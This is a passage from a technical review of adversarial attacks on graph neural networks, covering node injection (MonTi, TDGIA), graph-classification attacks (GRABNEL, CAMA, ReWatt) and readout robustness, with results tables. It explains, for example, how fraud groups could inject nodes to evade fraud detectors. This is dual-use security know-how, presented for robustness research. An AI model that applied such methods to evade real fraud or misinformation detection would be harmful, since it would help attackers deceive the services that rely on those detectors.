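These results do not test the √(*d* + 1) rule. A direct attack edits only the target, so it has no budget to divide among nodes, and an influencer attack uses the targeted weights. Some of the differences are also small. On Cora, the direct attacks succeeded in 46 and 39 of 200 attempts on only 40 targets.

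SepAttack's advantage is surprising because each feature change in a linear model adds a fixed amount to the target's margin, so a greedy search like Nettack's should already find the best set of changes. SepAttack may benefit from having access to the real model's weights, whereas Mafi and colleagues classify Nettack as having only partial knowledge. If the comparison kept Nettack's usual restrictions on which words it can add, those could also explain some of the difference.

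Mafi and colleagues suggest that their theorem also helps explain why earlier work found a degree bias in edge attacks. But the theorem covers only changes to features, and changing an edge alters the averaging weights. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that edge attacks select low-degree nodes.

### Where to attach an injected node

An attacker who injects a node controls both its features and its edges. As in an edge attack, a high-degree target has more original neighbours for the injected node to outweigh, so it needs more extreme features.

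A one-layer GCN shows by how much. The target and its original neighbours have the feature +1, and each of those neighbours has three edges. The attacker adds node X, which has a negative feature. The table shows how large that feature must be to change the target's label:

| Target's degree before the attack | X has one edge | X has five edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 25.0 |

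If features must stay within a realistic range, labels are much easier to change at low-degree nodes. Giving X five edges lets it reach five targets, but its feature must then be 1.7 times as large, because X's own degree also reduces its weight.

TDGIA, a 2021 attack, uses the graph's structure when choosing these connections. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) describes its method as "defective edge selection". TDGIA adds nodes one after another and gives each the same number of edges. The GCN calculation suggests why low-degree nodes would be vulnerable to such an attack. This is a reason to expect TDGIA to prefer them, but it doesn't show which nodes TDGIA selects.

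### MonTi: sharing edges among injected nodes

Choi and colleagues developed MonTi for attacks by groups of fraudsters who want a model to label them as benign. The targets are a group's existing nodes, such as fake reviews, and the attacker adds new nodes to disguise them. MonTi creates all the new nodes at once, so it can give some of them more edges than others.

MonTi first uses a learned score to narrow down the existing nodes near the targets. The score depends on inputs such as a node's features, its degree and how many targets it is linked to. A transformer, a neural network that compares all the items in a set with one another, then processes the targets, the remaining candidates and the new nodes together. MonTi uses the transformer's output to generate the new nodes' features and a score for every possible new edge.

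MonTi first connects each new node to one of the targets. It then uses the rest of the edge budget on the highest-scoring pairs, which can link a new node to a target, a candidate or another new node. With three new nodes and nine edges, for example, MonTi gives each node one edge and can distribute the other six unevenly, whereas a fixed rule would give each node three.

Choi and colleagues include degree among MonTi's inputs because it indicates how susceptible a node is to changes among its neighbours. MonTi learns from the attack's results how to use degree and the other inputs, and has no rule that favours low-degree nodes.

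#### How much the distribution of edges matters

Choi and colleagues tested what each part of MonTi contributes on GossipCop-S, a graph of news articles linked by the users who shared them. The attacker planned the changes on a GCN and then attacked three models designed for fraud detection. The table shows the share of targets that the models misclassified:

| Version of the attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
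|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.0% | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| Full MonTi | 88.8% | 89.9% | 43.7% |
| Fixed number of edges per new node | 87.3% | 88.7% | 42.2% |
| Random edges | 79.6% | 81.4% | 39.3% |
| Random features | 78.2% | 77.8% | 25.7% |

Distributing the edges flexibly added only 1.2 to 1.5 points, which for GAGA is less than the standard deviation of 1.9 points in the main experiment. Choosing which nodes to connect mattered more, and choosing the features mattered most. As with GAIM, the attack depends more on the features of the edited or added nodes than on where they are in the graph.

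MonTi also did more damage than TDGIA when the attacked model was an ordinary GCN. YelpChi is a graph of reviews, and LifeIns is a graph of insurance claims:

| Graph | Edges per node | No attack | TDGIA | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 234 | 46.7% | 42.9% | 92.6% |
| YelpChi | 84 | 87.1% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| LifeIns | 7 | 27.7% | 83.3% | 99.5% |

TDGIA raised the misclassification rate only on LifeIns, by far the sparsest graph. This fits the idea that an injected node has less influence where degrees are high, but the graphs also differ in their features and in how fraudsters connect to other nodes. High density doesn't prevent injection attacks, since MonTi succeeded on GossipCop-S.

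MonTi was also most effective against groups with many neighbours. Choi and colleagues sorted the groups by the number of targets plus their direct neighbours. Against CARE-GNN, the attack raised the misclassification rate from 48.0% to 58.7% for groups with totals of at most ten, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for groups with totals above 1,000. This seems to reverse the usual pattern, in which low-degree targets are easier to attack, but the budget also grew with the total, up to a limit, from one injected node for the smallest groups to many for the largest.

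## Attacks on graph classification compared

In graph classification, the readout makes the label depend on every node, so changing an edge anywhere can affect it. If the readout adds up the node representations *h* and a single linear layer follows, the graph's score for class *c* is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{v} w_c \cdot h_v$$

where *w* holds the layer's weights for that class and *b* is a constant. The attacker has to outweigh the contributions of the whole graph, not just those of one node's neighbours.

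Some methods for attacking node classification don't work on graph classification. Nodes there have no labels of their own, so an attacker can't link a node to one from a different class. Wan and colleagues add that attacks like Nettack need the model's training data to train a surrogate, and someone attacking a graph classifier usually doesn't have the training graphs or their labels.

### How GRABNEL searches

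GRABNEL, a black-box attack by Wan and colleagues (2021), submits modified versions of a graph to the classifier. The attacker sees the probability of each class, but not the model's weights, gradients or training data. The attack tries to increase a loss, defined as the logarithm of the highest probability given to a wrong class minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. When the loss is positive, the classifier predicts a wrong class.

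Each query may cost money or attract attention, so GRABNEL uses Bayesian optimisation to decide which graphs to submit. A simple statistical model predicts the loss on untried graphs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The attacker submits the most promising graphs and updates the statistical model with the results.

To make these predictions, GRABNEL gives each node a code that depends on its own features and those of its neighbours. It then counts the nodes with each code and uses linear regression to predict the loss from the counts. This regression is a narrower surrogate than Nettack's because it learns only how changes to one particular graph affect the loss, not how to classify graphs.

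The search divides its queries into stages, one for each permitted edge change. With a budget of five changes and 200 queries, for example, each stage has 40 queries:

1. GRABNEL generates candidates that differ from the current graph by one added or deleted edge.
2. It submits the candidates that the regression rates most promising, and stops if one of them changes the label.
3. If the stage runs out of queries, it keeps the change that raised the loss most and starts the next stage from there.

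GRABNEL generates candidates by taking edge changes that have already raised the loss in the current stage, keeping one end of each and moving the other. A later stage can undo an earlier change, so GRABNEL often uses fewer changes than its budget allows.

### Results and budget

GRABNEL lowered a GCN's accuracy from 71.73% to 10.82% on PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs with two classes. The next table compares GRABNEL with three other attacks. The random and genetic attacks also query the model, and the genetic attack combines and mutates promising sets of changes. The gradient attack needs full access to the model.

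| Attack | PROTEINS, GCN | PROTEINS, GIN | IMDB-M, GCN | IMDB-M, GIN | COLLAB, GCN | COLLAB, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 48.9% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Random | 19.5% | 23.2% | 47.4% | 40.4% | 67.0% | 73.0% |
| Genetic | 14.9% | 15.5% | 47.8% | 39.7% | 58.6% | 72.3% |
| Gradient | 50.6% | 11.9% | 39.3% | 37.6% | 36.7% | 54.0% |
| GRABNEL | 10.8% | 10.7% | 45.2% | 38.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

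The budget explains much of the large fall on PROTEINS, since even random changes lowered the GCN's accuracy to 19.5%. For a graph with *n* nodes, the attacker could change up to 0.03*n*² edges. An average PROTEINS graph has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so the limit is about 46 changes, or 63% of the number of edges. The same rule allows only about 7% in an average COLLAB graph and 8% in an average IMDB-M graph.

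Wan and colleagues also attacked the GCN on PROTEINS with smaller budgets. They compared GRABNEL with a random search that also proceeds one edge at a time:

| Budget | Changes allowed in an average graph | Accuracy after GRABNEL | Accuracy after random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03*n*² | 46 | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| 0.003*n*² | 5 | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.001*n*² | 1 or 2 | 52.6% | 60.5% |

With the largest budget, so many changes alter the label that a random search finds them as well as GRABNEL does. The results with smaller budgets are better evidence that GRABNEL finds especially damaging edges. They also show that the GCN is fragile, because one or two changes in an average graph lowered its accuracy by 19 points.

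Results were mixed on other graphs and models. Graph U-Net, which repeatedly discards the nodes it scores lowest, still had 58.8% accuracy on PROTEINS after the GRABNEL attack, down from 79.5%. Wan and colleagues also converted images of handwritten digits into graphs of about 75 image patches and let the attacker swap edge weights. Successful attacks needed only 1.84 swaps on average.

### Three patterns in the selected edges

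Wan and colleagues described three patterns in examples of successful attacks, but they did not count how often each pattern occurs or compare it with random changes.

#### Clustered edges

The changed edges often shared a node or lay close together. Wan and colleagues see this as consistent with the spectral bounds of Kenlay and colleagues, which favour clustered changes. But in small graphs, random changes often share nodes too. An average IMDB-M graph has 13 nodes, and if an attacker changes five pairs of nodes at random, at least two of the pairs will share a node 99% of the time.

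GRABNEL's search may also contribute, because it looks for new candidates at nodes where a change has already raised the loss. It does this within a stage, though, so it doesn't force edges from different stages to share a node.

Wan and colleagues also tested GRABNEL on PROTEINS while allowing it to add edges only between nodes at most two steps apart, and its success rate hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the edges were already clustered. But the rule limits the distance between the two ends of an edge, not the distance between different edges, so the result shows more directly that the attack doesn't need to link distant nodes.

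#### Altered communities

Many IMDB-M graphs consist of communities. Against GCN, GRABNEL tended to weaken this structure by adding edges between communities or deleting edges within them. Against GIN, it tended to strengthen the structure by adding edges within communities and deleting edges between them. Wan and colleagues report similar observations on PROTEINS and suggest that the models may be sensitive to changes in community structure.

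The reason the direction differs is unclear. The GCN in these experiments has three layers and a max readout, which takes the highest value of each feature over all nodes. GIN has five layers, a sum readout and no degree-based weights. Any of these differences could contribute. The direction could also depend on the class of the graph, since an attack that makes a graph look less like one class may need to make it look more like another.

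The examples from IMDB-M may not be typical, either, because the pattern describes a small group of vulnerable graphs. GRABNEL attacked only graphs that the GCN had classified correctly, and it succeeded on about one in ten of them, lowering the model's accuracy from 50.5% to 45.2%.

#### Low-degree nodes and fake news

The evidence about low-degree nodes comes mainly from an experiment on fake news. Each graph is a Twitter cascade: a tweet and the retweets and replies that followed. The nodes are accounts, with features such as age and number of followers. A GCN predicts whether the rumour in each cascade is true, false or mixed. The dataset contains 4,746 cascades of at least five nodes.

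Wan and colleagues let the attacker add new accounts but not edit existing accounts or connections. It could add up to 5% of the number already in the cascade, each with no more edges than the average node. The new accounts had the lowest age and follower count in the cascade, so they looked like recent ones. GRABNEL reduced the classifier's effectiveness by about a third. Random injection also worked reasonably well, because the cascades are small enough for a random search to try most of the options.

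In the successful examples, the new accounts attached to peripheral nodes and almost never replied to or retweeted the original tweet. Wan and colleagues connect this to the spectral bounds and to the low-degree neighbours that Nettack selects in node classification. They also see a reason to expect attacks on graph classification to favour high-degree nodes, because a change there affects more of the nodes that the readout combines.

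This result also lacks a baseline. A cascade has only one original tweet, so in a cascade with 20 accounts, a random new edge would attach to it only 5% of the time. "Almost never" is evidence of a preference only if it means clearly less often than that.

### An injected node in a star

A readout can change the role of degree, as a small calculation shows. The example graph is a star whose centre is linked to nine leaves, like a tweet with nine retweets. The model is a linear GCN without *W* that outputs the sum of all node representations. The attacker adds a node X with one edge, either to a leaf or to the centre.

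With one layer, X's feature counts at X itself and at the node it joins. Its total weight in the output is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 3}} = 0.91 \text{ at a leaf}, \qquad \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 11}} = 0.71 \text{ at the centre.}$$

The leaf is the better choice, as in node classification. With two layers, the total is 0.83 in both places, because the centre also passes X's feature on to the nine leaves.

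These totals ignore how the new edge changes the weights of the other nodes. To include that effect, suppose that every original node has the feature +1 and X has −1. The last two columns show how far the graph's output falls:

| Layers | Weight of X at a leaf | Weight of X at the centre | Fall in output, X at a leaf | Fall in output, X at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
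| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

With two or three layers, attaching X to the centre does more damage. This is a calculation for one idealised graph, not an experimental result, but it shows that when the readout is a sum, GCN weights alone are no reason for an attacker to avoid the original tweet.

A max readout could be such a reason. If the fake-news classifier has the same design as Wan and colleagues' other GCNs, it uses a max readout, and one large change at a single node may matter more than many small ones. With three layers, X's feature has a weight of 0.30 at the leaf X joins, but only 0.16 at the centre.

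### Changing one edge in synthetic graphs

Dai and colleagues attacked graph classifiers in 2018. They generated 15,000 random graphs with one, two or three connected components (groups of nodes with no edges between them) and trained a model to predict the number of components. Because the true number is easy to check, they could reject any change that altered it, so an attack succeeded only if the model made a real mistake.

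Their main attack, RL-S2V, needs only the predicted labels. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose one end of an edge and then the other. The model under attack, structure2vec, passes information along the edges for a fixed number of steps. The table shows its accuracy:

| Attack | 15–20 nodes, 2 steps | 15–20 nodes, 4 steps | 90–100 nodes, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
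| None | 93.2% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Random | 78.7% | 95.1% | 80.9% |
| Gradient | 69.5% | 95.8% | 67.8% |
| Genetic | 39.9% | 65.3% | 61.6% |
| RL-S2V | 42.9% | 70.2% | 64.5% |

In one graph classification case, the gradient attack did slightly less damage than random changes, but in Dai and colleagues' node classification experiments it did nearly as much damage as an exhaustive search. They suggest that the readout in graph classification sends the gradient back to every node, which makes the gradients for most edges similar.

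This explanation does not seem to hold for graph classification in general, since Wan and colleagues' gradient attack was the strongest on IMDB-M. The synthetic graphs may be a special case because all their nodes have the same feature, so only the graph's structure can make the gradients differ between edges.

Dai and colleagues show three successful attacks by RL-S2V on a model that could in principle use information from four steps away. Two of the attacks linked nodes that had been four steps apart, and the third linked nodes two steps apart. They conclude that the model did not use information from four steps away well.

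When Wan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRABNEL and a budget of one edge, the attack added edges more often than it deleted them, and the added edges often formed rings. They suggest that rings cause misclassification because rings are rare in the training graphs. But the rules of the experiment also produce this pattern. The attacker may not connect two components, and any edge added within a component closes a ring. The attacker also may not split a component, so it can delete only edges that are already part of a ring.

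### How the readout affects robustness

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, compare readouts in theory and in experiments. For attacks on node features, they derive upper limits on the average change in the output. In a GCN, the limits for the three common readouts share a factor for the size of the attack and of the model's weights. They differ in how they depend on the graph:

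| Readout | Part of the limit that depends on the graph | Value for the star with nine leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum of all nodes' walk weights | 8.62 |
| Average | The same sum divided by the number of nodes | 0.86 |
| Max | Largest walk weight of any node, times a factor for the size of the graph or output | 6.68 |

The values are for a two-layer GCN with at least ten output features. In this setting, a node's walk weight equals its total influence in one layer, which is 2.11 for the centre and 0.72 for a leaf.

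With a max readout, the limit depends on a single node, which in the star is the centre. Ennadir and colleagues infer that this readout may be especially vulnerable when an attacker edits high-degree nodes, but they do not measure which nodes an attack selects. Their limits for GIN are particularly loose, because they stay above zero even if the attacker changes nothing.

A lower limit on the change in output does not necessarily mean that fewer labels change. An average readout divides the attacker's effect by the number of nodes, but it divides the original signal by the same number. The next table shows the accuracy of a two-layer GCN before and after a gradient attack on up to 30% of the edges:

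| Readout | PROTEINS | D&D | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 74.2% → 45.8% | 75.1% → 6.7% | 70.6% → 23.4% |
| Average | 70.8% → 34.2% | 70.1% → 12.6% | 67.9% → 14.1% |
| Max | 73.2% → 28.2% | 74.1% → 8.7% | 68.2% → 19.7% |
| RS-Pool | 73.5% → 51.9% | 74.6% → 30.4% | 70.1% → 26.3% |

The sum readout has the highest theoretical limit, but it kept more accuracy than the average and max readouts on PROTEINS and NCI1. None of the three was consistently the most robust. With the sum readout, the gradient attack did at least as much damage as random and genetic attacks on all eight datasets in the study, which is further evidence against Dai and colleagues' explanation.

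RS-Pool, Ennadir and colleagues' own readout, represents the graph by its dominant singular vector, the combination of features that best summarises all the node representations. If this combination is much stronger than the next one, changes to a few nodes move it very little. On all three datasets in the table, RS-Pool was the most robust of the eight readouts tested, although the attack still caused most D&D graphs to be misclassified.

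Some models shrink the graph in stages before the final readout. *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark* (2024) reports that methods that merge nodes into clusters are generally more robust than methods that discard nodes, but the benchmark tested random changes to edges and features. An attacker could look for changes that make a model discard important nodes, which random noise would rarely do.

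### Selecting nodes by their contribution to the label

An attacker can also use a graph classifier's score to choose which nodes to edit. With a sum readout and one linear layer, the score is a sum of one term per node. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack, CAMA, that ranks nodes by these terms. It then edits the features of the highest-ranked nodes or changes edges among them.

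Wang and colleagues compared the average degree of the nodes that different feature attacks selected. The table includes the two random-walk methods of Ma and colleagues:

| Dataset | Random selection | Importance score | Corrected score | CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 2.23 | 2.99 | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| COX2 | 2.00 | 3.18 | 2.49 | 2.26 |
| PROTEINS | 3.74 | 4.73 | 4.13 | 4.11 |
| NCI1 | 2.14 | 2.96 | 2.64 | 1.92 |

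The nodes CAMA selects have a slightly lower average degree than randomly selected nodes on two datasets and a slightly higher one on the other two, so the nodes that contribute most to the label are not consistently low or high in degree. The random-walk methods select nodes of higher degree, but their scores favour such nodes by design. Wang and colleagues' broader statement that existing attacks tend to select high-degree nodes is based on these methods and others that rank nodes by centrality, so it is weak evidence about attacks that choose edges by their effect on the loss.

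CAMA reduced accuracy much more than the methods that select high-degree nodes. On NCI1, editing 10% of the nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy by 33.6 percentage points with CAMA, 17.5 with the importance score, 17.3 with the highest-degree nodes and 16.1 with random nodes. Choosing high-degree nodes was barely better than choosing at random. Part of CAMA's advantage may come from extra attempts, because it ranks the nodes once for each class and once overall, then tries the rankings one at a time until the label changes. With two classes, it gets up to three attempts.

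Wang and colleagues also find that CAMA's top five nodes have a lower average closeness centrality than the five nodes of highest degree (0.22 compared with 0.25). This does not show that CAMA tends to select peripheral nodes, because high-degree nodes tend to be central and the comparison includes no random nodes.

#### Clustering in other attacks

In one example from MUTAG, a dataset of small molecules, the gradient attack and ReWatt selected edges clustered around a single node, while CAMA's were more spread out. Wang and colleagues treat clustering as a weakness that makes an attack easier to notice. CAMA also lowered a GCN's accuracy on MUTAG by 11.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the gradient attack. Clustering may therefore be common but unnecessary for an effective attack.

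ReWatt (2019) uses reinforcement learning to rewire edges. It replaces an edge between *u* and *v* with one between *u* and a node at most two steps from *u*. Each rewiring deletes one edge and adds another, so ReWatt's choices cannot indicate whether deletion or addition is more effective.

The number of edges may matter for some models. In Wang and colleagues' tests on three social network datasets, ReWatt, which keeps the number of edges constant, damaged a GCN more than random changes did, but damaged GIN less. On IMDB-BINARY, for example, the GCN lost 6.1 points under ReWatt and 0.8 under random changes, while GIN lost 3.2 under ReWatt and 7.6 under random changes. GIN may be sensitive to changes in the number of edges because it does not scale its sums.

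#### Additions and deletions

Wang and colleagues varied how similar two nodes had to be before CAMA could change the edge between them. Without restrictions, the attack lowered accuracy on MUTAG from 83.0% to 71.4%. When it could add edges only between less similar nodes, accuracy fell to between 66.6% and 67.7%. When it could delete edges only between similar nodes, the attack was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy as high as 72.5%.

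MUTAG has only 188 graphs, so the gain from choosing additions more carefully is about seven to nine graphs, and the loss from restricting deletions is at most two. The result fits the pattern in node classification, where the added edges that do damage join dissimilar nodes. But it concerns which edges to add or delete, and does not show whether additions do more damage than deletions.

### Node and graph classification side by side

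For node classification, Chanda, Heidari Gheshlaghi and Yahya Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, find that adding edges between classes has a greater effect than deleting edges within a class. Their attack changes only edges between nodes that an explanation method marks as important to the model's predictions.

Hussain and colleagues found that attacks on node classification do more damage when they link distant nodes, while the edges GRABNEL changes to attack graph classification cluster together. The first finding is about the distance between the two ends of a new edge, and the second is about the distance between different changed edges. Both can be true, because an attack could link one node to several distant ones.

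| Property | Node classification | Graph classification |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of the nodes used | Added neighbours had low degree in citation networks (Fang and colleagues) | No comparable measurement for edge attacks. Injected accounts avoided the original tweet in examples (Wan and colleagues). Feature edits were close to random selection in degree (Wang and colleagues) |
| Distance between the ends of a new edge | Distant links did more damage in global attacks (Hussain and colleagues) | A limit of two steps hardly weakened GRABNEL on PROTEINS (Wan and colleagues) |
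| Distance between changed edges | No comparable measurement. In direct attacks, all changed edges share the target by definition | Often clustered, but only in examples (Wan and colleagues) |
| Communities | No comparable measurement. Added edges almost always join different classes (Fang and colleagues) | Weakened in attacks on a GCN and strengthened in attacks on GIN, but only in examples (Wan and colleagues) |
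| Additions and deletions | Adding edges between classes did more damage than deleting edges within a class (Chanda and colleagues) | No comparable measurement. Additions were more common in synthetic graphs, where the rules excluded many deletions (Wan and colleagues) |
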